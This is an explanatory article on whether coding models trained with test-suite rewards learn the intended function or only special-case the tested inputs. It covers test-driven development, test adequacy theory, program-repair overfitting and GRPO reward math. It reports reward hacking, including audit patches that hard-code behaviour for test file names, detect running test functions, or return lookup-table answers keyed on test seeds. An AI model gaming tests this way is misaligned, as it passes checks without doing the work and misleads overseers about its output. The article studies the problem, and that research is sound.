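# Do coding models rewarded for passing tests learn the intended function or only the tested inputs?

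## From test-first programming to tests as a reward

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Programmers collect such tests into suites and run them after every change. Developers of AI coding models also use these suites in training. The model writes a program, a machine runs the tests, and a program that passes earns a numerical reward, which the training algorithm uses to make similar programs more likely. But a suite covers only finitely many inputs, and a program can pass it by recognising those inputs and returning the expected answers, which programmers call hard-coding or special-casing. A model trained this way might learn only to satisfy the tests, or it might learn to write the intended function, meaning the input-output behaviour that the task description specifies for every valid input.

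The problem predates coding models and comes up in the first hour of most courses on test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before code.

### Writing the test first

Test-driven development (TDD) grew out of the "test-first programming" of the late 1990s. Beck (2002), in *Test-Driven Development*, reduced it to two rules: write new code only when an automated test has failed, and eliminate duplication. Under these rules, the programmer repeatedly writes a small test and watches it fail (red), makes it pass as quickly as possible (green), and then tidies up the code (refactor). Beck allows "committing whatever sins necessary" in the green step and leaves elegance to the refactor step. In December 2023, Beck restated the method in *Canon TDD* and added a step before the cycle, in which the programmer lists all the scenarios the code should handle. The programmer then turns exactly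 one of them at a time into a runnable test.

Suppose the task is a function `is_even(n)` that returns True for even whole numbers and False for odd ones. The first test checks that `is_even(1)` is False. The quickest program that passes is a constant:

```
def is_even(n):
    return False
```

Three more tests follow, for 2, 3 and 4. A programmer in a hurry can satisfy them all with a chain of "if" statements:

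```
def is_even(n):
    if n == 2: return True
    if n == 4: return True
    return False
```

The function passes all four tests but is wrong for 6, 8 and every larger even number. DaedTech's *TDD*, a programming blog post on this example, extends this approach to an absurd loop that compares the input with each even number in turn, up to the largest integer the machine can hold. The sensible program is `return n % 2 == 0`, which checks whether dividing by 2 leaves no remainder.

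Some programmers play a game, which one of them calls "evil coder", in which the player answers each new test with a program known to be wrong that still passes every test so far. The only permitted reply is another test. The wrong program may not be more complicated than the correct one. Without this limit the game would never end, because a long enough list of answers passes any finite set of tests. One example uses the Fibonacci numbers, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. Returning 0 passes the test for position 0. Returning the position itself passes positions 0 and 1. Returning the position for 0 and 1, and the position minus one after that, passes every test up to position 4. Changing that program to return the position itself from 5 onward also passes the test for position 5. The correct program becomes the easier one to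 write only at the seventh test, which expects 8 at position 6.

A commenter under *Coding Rationally*, an introduction to TDD for non-programmers, states the same idea as a rule: write the simplest, "wrongest" code that passes, then the simplest test that exposes it. Another commenter objects that this is mostly a waste of time once a programmer has learned the lesson. Competitive programmers might disagree, since constructing tests that break plausible but wrong solutions is a core skill in their contests, according to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026).

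### What keeps programmers from stopping at the chain

In test-driven development (TDD), returning the constant a test expects is acceptable as a temporary step. QWAN's *TDD Heuristics* recommends this kind of fake, but QWAN's consultants refuse to fake with "if" statements or flags because they have got stuck doing so. The guide gives two ways to replace a fake with a real implementation.

One is triangulation, in which the programmer adds a second example and generalises the code to cover both. Beck illustrates this with a method that compares two sums of money. A test that $5 equals $5 passes if the method always returns True. A second test, that $5 does not equal $6, fails, and Beck then writes the real comparison. The second test did not require this, because one more "if" would have handled the $6, just as two were enough for `is_even` on four inputs. Triangulation depends on the programmer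 preferring a general rule to another clause. DaedTech argues for the rule on the grounds that each new clause makes the program longer without bringing it closer to finished.

The other way to get from a fake implementation to a general one is to remove duplication, including values that appear in both the test and the code. In Beck's book, a fake addition returns $10, and Beck points out that this $10 is really the $5 + $5 in the test. Beck's *Why TDD Doesn't Lead to Dumb Code* applies the idea to the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1. Two tests, for 1 and 2, pass with a program that returns 1 for 1 and otherwise returns 2. That 2 can be written as 2 × 1, where the 2 is the input `n` and the 1 is the factorial of the number below, so the line becomes `return n * factorial(n - 1)`. Both versions pass the same two tests, and the step from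 one to the other came from somebody who knew what a factorial is.

The other safeguards depend on that knowledge. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Test-Driven Development*, describe the practice as a series of predictions. Before each run, the programmer predicts whether the test will fail and how, then stops to investigate if the prediction is wrong. They say TDD helps programmers write what they meant to write but doesn't help those who have misunderstood the task. Beck admits that some of his code carried as many as thirteen special cases, sometimes for years, before the general rule became apparent. He says programmers never go on copying cases endlessly, because they get bored first.

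An informal experiment gives some idea of how much of this still happens without a person. For *TDD inside the agent loop*, a technologist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 build small business programs as an agent, writing and running its own code, sometimes with TDD instructions and sometimes without. The agent sometimes skipped the step of seeing a new test fail, or wrote so far ahead that the next test passed at once. Some of its tests got the "expected" answer by re-running the code under test, which is similar to a mistake Beck warns against, pasting computed values into the test. In one TDD run, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and a test required that wrong total. The experiment found no clear difference between the workflows, but this is weak evidence because there were only five batches of solutions and another model judged their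 quality. The individual failures still show that the agent could follow the red and green steps with nobody checking why a test had failed.

### Tests as a reward

The tests in the Thoughtworks experiment guided a model that was already trained, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tests to train the model. "Verifiable" means that an automatic check determines the reward, rather than a human rater or a second model as in other methods. For code, the check is a test suite, and the training loop runs as follows.

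1. The trainer takes a programming task from a dataset and gives its description to the model as a prompt, sometimes with a few example tests.
2. The model writes one or more programs. It samples them, choosing each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities, so that several attempts at one task usually differ.
3. A separate system runs each program on the test inputs, normally with a time limit.
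4. A reward function turns the results into a number.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with relatively high rewards become more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Then the loop starts again with other tasks.

Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule for producing programs from prompts. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce Research, is an early example. It used a reward with four levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. Each sampled program was compared with a baseline, the program the model produced when it always took its most probable next piece of text, and was reinforced only if it scored higher. A second network, the critic, estimated which parts of the program contributed to its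 score.

Later systems often use simpler rewards. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard form. If the suite T consists of pairs of an input I_j and a correct output O_j, then a program C earns

R(C, T) = 1 if running C on I_j gives O_j for every pair in T, and 0 otherwise.

The paper adds that this reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and the expected outputs are trustworthy. The reward is simple to implement. The version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the test tool reports success and 0.0 otherwise.

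Whole-suite rewards of this kind are mainstream, according to *Beyond Binary* (2026), but they are sparse. On a hard task every attempt may score zero, so the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The alternative is partial credit. The training run in *ExecVerify* (2026) sampled eight programs per prompt for 500 steps and rewarded each program with the fraction of tests it passed. On the four tests for `is_even`, the three schemes would give the following rewards.

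| Program | All or nothing | Fraction passed | CodeRL's four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns False | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Returns True for 2 and 4, otherwise False | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Returns `n % 2 == 0` | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |

Partial credit gives even the constant some reward, and none of the schemes distinguishes the chain from the correct program. DeepCoder, an open coding model from 2025, was rewarded only when its program passed all the tests sampled for a problem. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reported that such a reward prevents the model from learning tricks like printing memorised answers to public tests. That is true only if the sampled tests include some whose answers the model cannot look up. DeepCoder's developers, Agentica and Together AI, also found that flawed or missing tests in the datasets produced misleading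 rewards, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This filter removes test suites that would reject a correct program, but not suites that accept wrong ones.

### Who sees which tests

It therefore matters a great deal which tests the model can read. Visible tests are those the model can read while it writes the program. Hidden tests decide the reward, but the model cannot read them. Held-out tests are used in neither the prompt nor the reward; researchers use them to measure what the programs do on new inputs.

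MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, uses visible tests, with three per problem printed in the prompt. Le and colleagues noted in 2022 that this might lead models, "very occasionally", to overfit by hard-coding an "if" expression. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) uses both visible and hidden tests. The model gets several attempts and, after each one, sees a public test that its program failed, but its reward is the pass rate on hidden tests. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which applies the test-first idea to the instructions for AI agents, calls 30 to 60% of its tests "hidden" but uses them only for reporting, so they are held-out tests in the sense above.

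Hidden tests restore a little of what TDD's safeguards provide, since a model cannot write a clause for an input it has no way of knowing, but the RLVR loop otherwise has no equivalent for most of them. It has no refactoring step, and because the reward depends only on outputs, it does not penalize a value copied from test to program. The loop also lacks triangulation in its original form, because Beck chooses the next test after looking at the current program, whereas an ordinary training suite is complete before the policy writes any code. A large suite partly makes up for this. The nearest equivalent to a person who knows what the code is for is the task description, which is in the prompt but not in the reward. If the policy prefers the remainder test to the chain, the preference has to come from what the model learned before this training, or from tests on which the two programs differ.

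### Two meanings of "learn"

Whether a model has learned the intended function can mean two things. The first is whether a program it submitted computes that function, which someone can investigate by reading the code or running it on new inputs. The second is whether training has made the model tend to write such programs for tasks it has not seen before, which requires comparing many programs from before and after training.

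One program can't always show whether the policy that wrote it habitually special-cases the tests. A policy may produce a chain of "if" statements once, by chance, early in training, without having that habit. Another may special-case whenever it can see the tests but write good programs when it cannot, so an evaluation without visible tests would find nothing wrong.

Training can also give a policy habits that favor the intended function. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning with a hidden grader, on a task about default parameter values in a programming language. The specification covered both named and nameless functions. The original model supported only nameless functions, tested only those, and failed the hidden tests. The trained model started from the named example in the specification, then looked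 for variants that might prove its reading wrong. According to the paper, a model that can't see the grader gets its best evidence about the reward from its own tests of the stated requirement, so attempts that include such tests tend to score higher.

### Three ways to pass and be wrong

A wrong program that the suite accepts is a false positive, and false positives come in three kinds.

A special-cased program, like the `is_even` that handles only 2 and 4, checks for the tested inputs and returns their answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models many opportunities to get around the tests on programming problems, found instances of models hard-coding answers in this way.

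A program may instead use a shortcut, a rule that happens to match the intended function on the tests. For example, the rule "position minus one" gives the correct Fibonacci number at positions 2, 3 and 4 without storing a list of answers.

The last kind is an honest attempt with a bug, such as Beck's finished factorial. It passes both tests and is right for every positive whole number, but given 0, whose factorial is 1 by convention, it calls itself endlessly. *Coding Rationally* gives an invented example in which a drawing program passes one test for drawing rectangles and another for drawing in turquoise, but draws something else when asked for a turquoise rectangle.

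All three earn full reward from a suite that misses the fault, but they tend to behave differently on new inputs. The special-cased program fails wherever the right answer differs from its default, the shortcut fails where its rule and the intended one disagree, and the buggy program may be right on nearly all inputs. The distinctions between them are not sharp, though. The evil coder's last wrong Fibonacci program applies "position minus one" for positions 2 to 4 and returns the position itself from 5 onward. This looks like a general rule with a threshold, but the threshold is there only because of the test at position 5.

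## How many wrong programs a test suite lets through

A test checks a program's output for one input and does not constrain its output for any other. For example, there are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible functions that return True or False for a whole number from 0 to 255, because each of the 256 inputs has two possible outputs. Each test of a new input halves the number of functions that remain possible. Three tests leave 2^253 functions, and 255 tests leave two, which differ only on the untested input.

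The functions that pass a test suite are also split evenly between the possible answers on any untested input. Of those that pass the four tests for `is_even`, exactly half return True for 6 and half return False, so anyone who expects True is relying on something other than the tests.

Software engineers have long known that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. A 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, opens with Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence". In the 1970s, researchers looked for a criterion for test sets that would guarantee that any program passing them was correct, but according to the survey, they soon recognised that no computable criterion could do this.

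Programmers settle for substitutes such as branch coverage, which requires the tests to run both sides of every "if". *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2012) gives an example of how little this can guarantee. Its example program sorts people into five categories by body mass index, but it ends the "normal" category at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one per category, exercise every branch and every path. All five pass, because none uses an index between 21 and 25.

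### Short rules and long tables

A preference for short programs may determine which of the remaining functions a model learns, since the tests can't distinguish between them. With tests on 1, 2 and 3, the special case `return n == 2` passes and has 13 characters, while the general rule `return n % 2 == 0` has 17. Adding a test on 4 lengthens the special case to `return n in (2, 4)`, which has 18. Each further even number tested adds at least three more characters to the special case, while the general rule stays at 17.

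The main structural difference between a lookup table and a general program is that the table grows with each test, but it may take many tests before the table is the longer of the two. If the general program takes 2,000 characters and the table takes 40 characters per test, the table is shorter until the suite has 50 tests.

Another candidate is a preference for code that resembles what people write. It would usually lead to the same choice, since programmers seldom publish tables of test answers. The pass-or-fail reward in RLVR includes neither preference.

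### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a programmer has finished a program that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs, and somebody then draws a test input at random. The program passes with probability 1 − e. If the tester draws n inputs independently, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that the program passes every test is

(1 − e)^n.

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes three random tests 85.7% of the time and 105 random tests about 0.5% of the time. A large suite is therefore good at catching common faults, but not rare ones. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand still passes 105 random tests about 90% of the time.

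Training involves many programs, and among many wrong programs one may get lucky. Suppose there are N candidates, fixed before anyone draws the tests. The chance that at least one candidate with an error rate above e passes is at most N(1 − e)^n, because the chance of any of several events is at most the sum of their chances. To keep this below some small number d, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e.

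With 1,000 candidates, e = 0.05 and d = 0.01, that comes to 231 tests. Results like this belong to the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" refers to e and "probably" to d.

The (1 − e)^n formula doesn't apply when the programmer has seen the tests. The `is_even` that handles only 2 and 4 is wrong on 126 of the 256 eight-bit numbers, so 20 tests drawn at random after it was written would miss the fault about once in a million tries. But a programmer who sees the 20 tests first can write a program that handles only those numbers, and it will always pass.

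The bound for N candidates covers all of them at once, so it holds even if the programmer looks at the tests before choosing one, provided the list of candidates didn't depend on the tests. It doesn't rule out a lookup table, because the table grows with the suite. If the candidates are all programs of up to 17 characters, the length of the remainder rule, at eight bits per character, then about 2,000 tests are enough for e = 0.05 and d = 0.01. Each extra character of permitted length raises the requirement by about 111 tests. Adding one more even number to the table takes at least three characters, which raises the requirement by more than 300 tests, so enlarging the suite never makes it large enough to cover the table. Drawing new inputs after the program is finished would avoid the problem, and some training methods do redraw them.

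### Testing as inference

In the early 1980s, researchers began to treat testing as the reverse of learning from examples. Weyuker (1983), in *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference*, proposed judging a test set by giving its inputs and outputs to a procedure that infers programs from examples. The test set is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both the program under test and its specification. Weyuker also built a prototype that inferred LISP programs.

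By this definition, the four tests for `is_even` are adequate if the inference procedure returns the remainder rule but not if it returns the chain, so the tests can't be judged adequate or inadequate on their own. In RLVR, the policy serves as the inference procedure. It has the task description as an additional clue, and it changes during training.

A year before Weyuker's paper, Budd and Angluin distinguished two notions of correctness. In the first, the tester compares the program's outputs with those of a correct program or a specification a machine can run. In the second, the tester has only a set of alternative programs and assumes that at least one is correct. A test set is then adequate if, for every alternative that behaves differently from the program under test, it includes an input on which the two programs' outputs differ.

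In 1996, Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, turned the second notion into a way of generating tests. It is close to a mechanical version of the "evil coder" game:

1. Start with no tests and a finite set of alternative programs.
2. Infer an alternative that agrees with the program under test on all the tests so far.
3. Look for an input on which the two programs differ, and add it as a test. If there is none, they are equivalent, so remove the alternative from the set.
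4. Repeat until no alternative remains that passes the tests.

The resulting tests rule out every alternative in the set that behaves differently, as long as the procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. No procedure can do this for all programs. The method also needs the set in advance. Bergadano and Gunetti note that the approaches to inference they discuss also have to fix the class of possible programs beforehand.

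Testers often design test suites on the assumption that the written program differs only slightly from the correct one. Kilpeläinen and Mannila call this the "competent programmer hypothesis" in *Generation of test cases for simple Prolog programs*. Similarly, in mutation testing, the tester plants small faults in a program and measures how many the suite detects. This is a sensible check on honest attempts with bugs, but a program that only looks up the test answers is very different from the correct one, so a suite could detect every planted fault and still accept it.

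Weyuker's idea remained mostly theoretical because exact inference usually needed an infeasible number of tests and gave only a yes or a no. Fraser and Walkinshaw instead inferred a model from one set of tests and measured its error rate on a second. Held-out tests similarly measure the error rate of a trained coding model.

### What happened when search met weak tests

Automated program repair showed the practical consequences years before RLVR. A typical repair tool takes a program that fails at least one test in its suite, tries many edits, and accepts any edit that makes the whole suite pass. GenProg, a well-known example, used a genetic algorithm that generated random patches, favoured those that passed more tests, and recombined and altered them. Its edits could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs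 in C programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the 414 reported patches and found that only 110 gave correct outputs on the test inputs. Some of the others passed because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

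Passing the real tests was also weak evidence that a patch was correct. GenProg had correct patches for 2 of the 105 bugs, and 104 of the 110 patches that passed amounted to deleting functionality. Often, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature removed the failure. In libtiff, the patches for one bug deleted a faulty safety check, which brought back a security hole that let attackers run their own code. To show how little GenProg's elaborate search had contributed, the team built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

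Better tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but didn't lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to expose those, it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct patch, and a stronger test suite can't help a search find a program it never generates. A later tool's set of possible edits contained correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches.

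A second 2015 study, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by Smith, Barr and colleagues, used held-out tests to evaluate patches for 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming class. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the requirements and one generated by a tool to cover every branch of a correct solution. GenProg searched for patches that passed the instructor's suite, and the researchers then ran those patches on the generated suite.

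The median GenProg patch passed all the instructor's tests, which guided the search, and 75% of the held-out tests. This difference in pass rates, called the held-out gap, was 25 percentage points. The gap was smaller when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, repair was more likely to break behaviour checked by the held-out tests than to fix it.

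Smith and colleagues found that the students' own fixes overfitted too. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, only how many they had passed, so they can't have hard-coded the answers. Hiding the tests was not enough to stop wrong programs from passing.

### What a pretrained model changes

Qi and colleagues argued that weak suites may be good enough for human developers, who understand the application and want a correct patch. GenProg had neither advantage. Prophet, a later repair tool, partly compensated by learning from open-source projects what successful human patches look like, then trying the most promising candidates first. It correctly fixed 14 of the same 105 bugs. Prophet also searched a different set of edits, so its learned preference may not fully explain this result.

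A language model pretrained on human code has a much richer preference of this kind. It also reads the task description, and many of its programs are real attempts at the task. The number of false positives a suite produces therefore depends on what the model tends to write as well as on the tests. Suppose 60% of a model's programs for a task are correct, and the other 40% are each wrong on 5% of inputs. Of the programs that pass, 36% are wrong if the suite has three random hidden tests, and 0.3% if it has 105. On a harder task, where only 5% of the programs are correct and the rest have the same error rate, 94% of the passing programs are wrong with three tests and 8% with 105.

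It therefore makes sense to call a test suite weak relative to a particular model if it accepts many of the wrong programs that model actually writes. A suite can be strong for easy tasks and weak for hard ones with the same number of tests.

Pretraining also widens the range of possible false positives. GenProg could delete a feature, but it could not invent a table of expected answers. A language model can write the table, the correct program, or almost anything in between. Pretraining on human code makes the table less likely at first, but reinforcement learning can make it more likely.

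### How weak the suites in use are

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and finds that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs. For example, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, about 80-fold. Models' scores on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on k. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong. An audit of the MBPP benchmark also found tests that accept wrong programs.

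Test suites for larger programs also let wrong code through. SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix reported issues in open-source Python projects, grading each patch with tests from the project. Annotators checked 1,699 of its tasks to produce a cleaner set of 500, SWE-bench Verified. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), they measured only whether the tests wrongly rejected good patches. Later audits checked whether the tests accepted incorrect patches. One found that the tests for 77% of the Verified tasks accept at least one.

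In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that passed a task's tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests that a fix had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the developers' real fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the real fix on 6 to 12 further inputs and counted the task as hackable if their behaviour differed. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 Verified tasks (22.4%), while Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs.

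The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave 28.6% for the weaker attacker, and Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%. Rajan later lowered the 28.6% figure after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable had passed only with the real fix. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks were hackable. The exact number is uncertain because the run did not save the full patches.

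Several of the successful patches special-cased the tests. One, for the web framework Django, set the security variables only for the file names used in the test. Another, for the astronomy library Astropy, changed its behaviour when either of two specific test functions was running. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark that its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing, an attack replaced a query rewriter with a table of the 16 tested queries.

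These rates depend on what counts as a wrong patch, since a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may be a valid alternative. If only differences on inputs described in the issue count, the rates on Verified fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 was also given part of the real fix, which a policy in training normally wouldn't have. Without that excerpt, its success rate dropped from 57.8% to 32.0%.

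Without the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches also matched the real fix, even though it was told to avoid solving the issue. Rajan suggests that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is the fix itself. This is what we would expect from the comparison of rules and tables, but Rajan notes that the model may also have memorised fixes from a well-known benchmark.

Rajan separately examined patches that models had written to solve the tasks. Some came from public leaderboards, and others came from training data that earlier developers had built by keeping attempts that passed the tests.

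| What Rajan examined | Counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks under deliberate attack** | | |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 tasks | 22.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 | 28 or 29 of 49 tasks per run | 57.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, Sonnet 5.5 | 23 of 100 tasks | 23% |
| **Passing patches from ordinary attempts** | | |
| SWE-smith training data | 60 of 873 patches | 6.9% |
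| R2E-Gym training data | 26 of 485 patches | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 9 of 384 patches | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, top five models | 12 of 1,344 patches | 0.9% |

The first half of the table gives the share of tasks where a model trying to find a wrong patch that passes the tests could do so. The second half gives the share of accepted patches that were wrong even though nobody had asked for wrong patches. The figures in the second half rely on language models to judge which differences were real errors, and a second reviewer counted 88 wrong SWE-smith patches instead of 60. Some of those patches exploited the tests. One checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a lookup table, and it ended up in the data used to train another coding model.

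Adding tests can catch more wrong patches, but the new tests can also reject correct ones. SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the Verified suites, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the project had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks before that evaluation because the tests demanded details specific to the reference patch. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote extra tests to block the successful attacks. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 failed on the developers' own fix.

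## What the reward reinforces when a wrong program passes

Some of the wrong patches Rajan found had passed their tests and ended up in training data. In RLVR, a wrong program that passes has a more direct effect, because its reward changes the policy that wrote it. The size of the change depends on the other programs the policy wrote for the same task.

### How GRPO scores a group of programs

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of programs for one prompt, and the test suite gives each program i a reward r_i. GRPO then computes the program's advantage:

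A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every piece of text in a program gets the same advantage. In the `is_even` chain, the clause for 4 therefore gets as much credit as the line that names the function.

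Suppose the policy writes eight programs and three pass. Two of the three compute the intended function and the third special-cases the tests. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing program gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77. The special-cased program gets the same value as the two correct ones. If the special-cased program had failed, each correct program would have got +1.73.

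If the special-cased program is the only one that passes, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331, so the program gets +2.65, about twice as much as before.

| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

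Some implementations use a slightly different standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) includes in its derivation. Using it would change 2.65 to 2.47 and 1.29 to 1.21.

The lower rows apply once a policy special-cases the tests most of the time. If seven special-cased programs pass and the eighth is an honest attempt that fails because of a small bug, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. If the honest attempt passes too, all eight get an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the correct program.

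### Why hard tasks push hardest

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) expresses GRPO's advantage for pass-or-fail rewards in terms of the pass rate p. A passing program gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so GRPO reinforces a pass more strongly the rarer it is. This is useful when the rare program is a real solution to a hard task, but a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage at the same pass rate.

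Hard tasks also make it more likely that the only passing programs in a group are special-cased. Suppose the policy special-cases in 1% of its attempts and all its other wrong programs fail. If 30% of its attempts are correct, about 0.6% of groups of eight contain a special-cased program and no correct one. If only 1% are correct, about 7% do.

A hard task has less total influence on a training run than one the model solves half the time. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the advantages for one task, ignoring their signs, add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where G is the size of the group and p is the fraction of its programs that pass. For eight programs, the total is 5.3 if one passes and 8 if four do. But when only one program passes, it receives the whole upward push.

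"Hard" here means that few programs pass, and a weak suite can make a difficult task look easy. In the earlier example, 5% of a model's programs are correct and each of the others is wrong on 5% of inputs. With three random tests, 86% of the programs pass, and each gets only about +0.40. A suite pushes the model hardest towards a wrong program when it rejects nearly all wrong programs but accepts one kind. Special-casing fits this description well because a lookup table can pass a suite of any size.

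Some variants of GRPO change these weights. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the only program to pass gets 0.875 instead of 2.65, and each of three passing programs gets 0.625. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) proposes a weighting that avoids overemphasising tasks the policy has almost solved, though it can still favour hard ones. Under both variants, a correct program and a special-cased one in the same group get the same weight, because both have a reward of 1.

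Over many updates, the outcome depends on which kind of passing program was more common at the start. Many GRPO runs include a penalty for moving far from the original model. In Mroueh's idealised analysis of that case, training multiplies the original probability of every passing program for a task by the same factor. A model that wrote four correct programs for each special-cased one keeps that ratio but fails less often. Gupta and Joshi point out that this analysis holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO makes whatever programs the checker accepts more likely.

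Without the penalty, the ratio can change. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) sort a model's answers to one prompt into recurring types and calculate how GRPO shifts probability between them. Among types that earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start displaces the rest. They derive this for different correct solutions, but the equations distinguish types only by their rewards, so the same should apply to a correct type competing with a special-cased one.

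Both analyses treat each task separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every task, so a habit it picks up on hard tasks could spread to easy ones.

### Random errors and the factor J

Researchers often model a faulty checker as one that makes random errors. It accepts each wrong program with a fixed probability, the false positive rate, and rejects each correct program with another, the false negative rate. In this model, the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct.

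Call the two rates a and b. A correct program then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If a fraction c of the programs are correct, the mean reward is

c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + c(1 − a − b).

GRPO subtracts this mean. Writing J for 1 − a − b, the average results are

- for a correct program: (1 − b) − (a + cJ) = (1 − c)J
- for a wrong program: a − (a + cJ) = −cJ

With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J. The false positive rate no longer appears as a separate term because it adds the same amount to every program's expected reward and to the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both values again but doesn't change their signs.

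J is known as Youden's index. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.7. Rad and colleagues show that in their model, wrong answers disappear over training if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative. At J = 0, the reward doesn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. As long as J is positive, more checker errors only slow learning, so J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect checker.

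They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on other tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At J = 0.3, though, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi. With a fixed training budget, errors that only slow learning can therefore lower the final score, and J alone doesn't determine that score even when the errors are random.

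Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

### Why a persistent error doesn't average out

A test suite's errors are normally systematic, meaning they depend on what the program does. The `is_even` that handles only 2 and 4 passes its four tests on every run, while a program that always returns False fails every time.

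The two kinds of error can produce the same overall statistics. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and one in ten of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 10%, J is 0.9, and 55% of all programs pass. If the errors are random, each wrong program earns an average reward of 0.1, which is 0.45 below the mean, so training makes all the wrong programs less likely.

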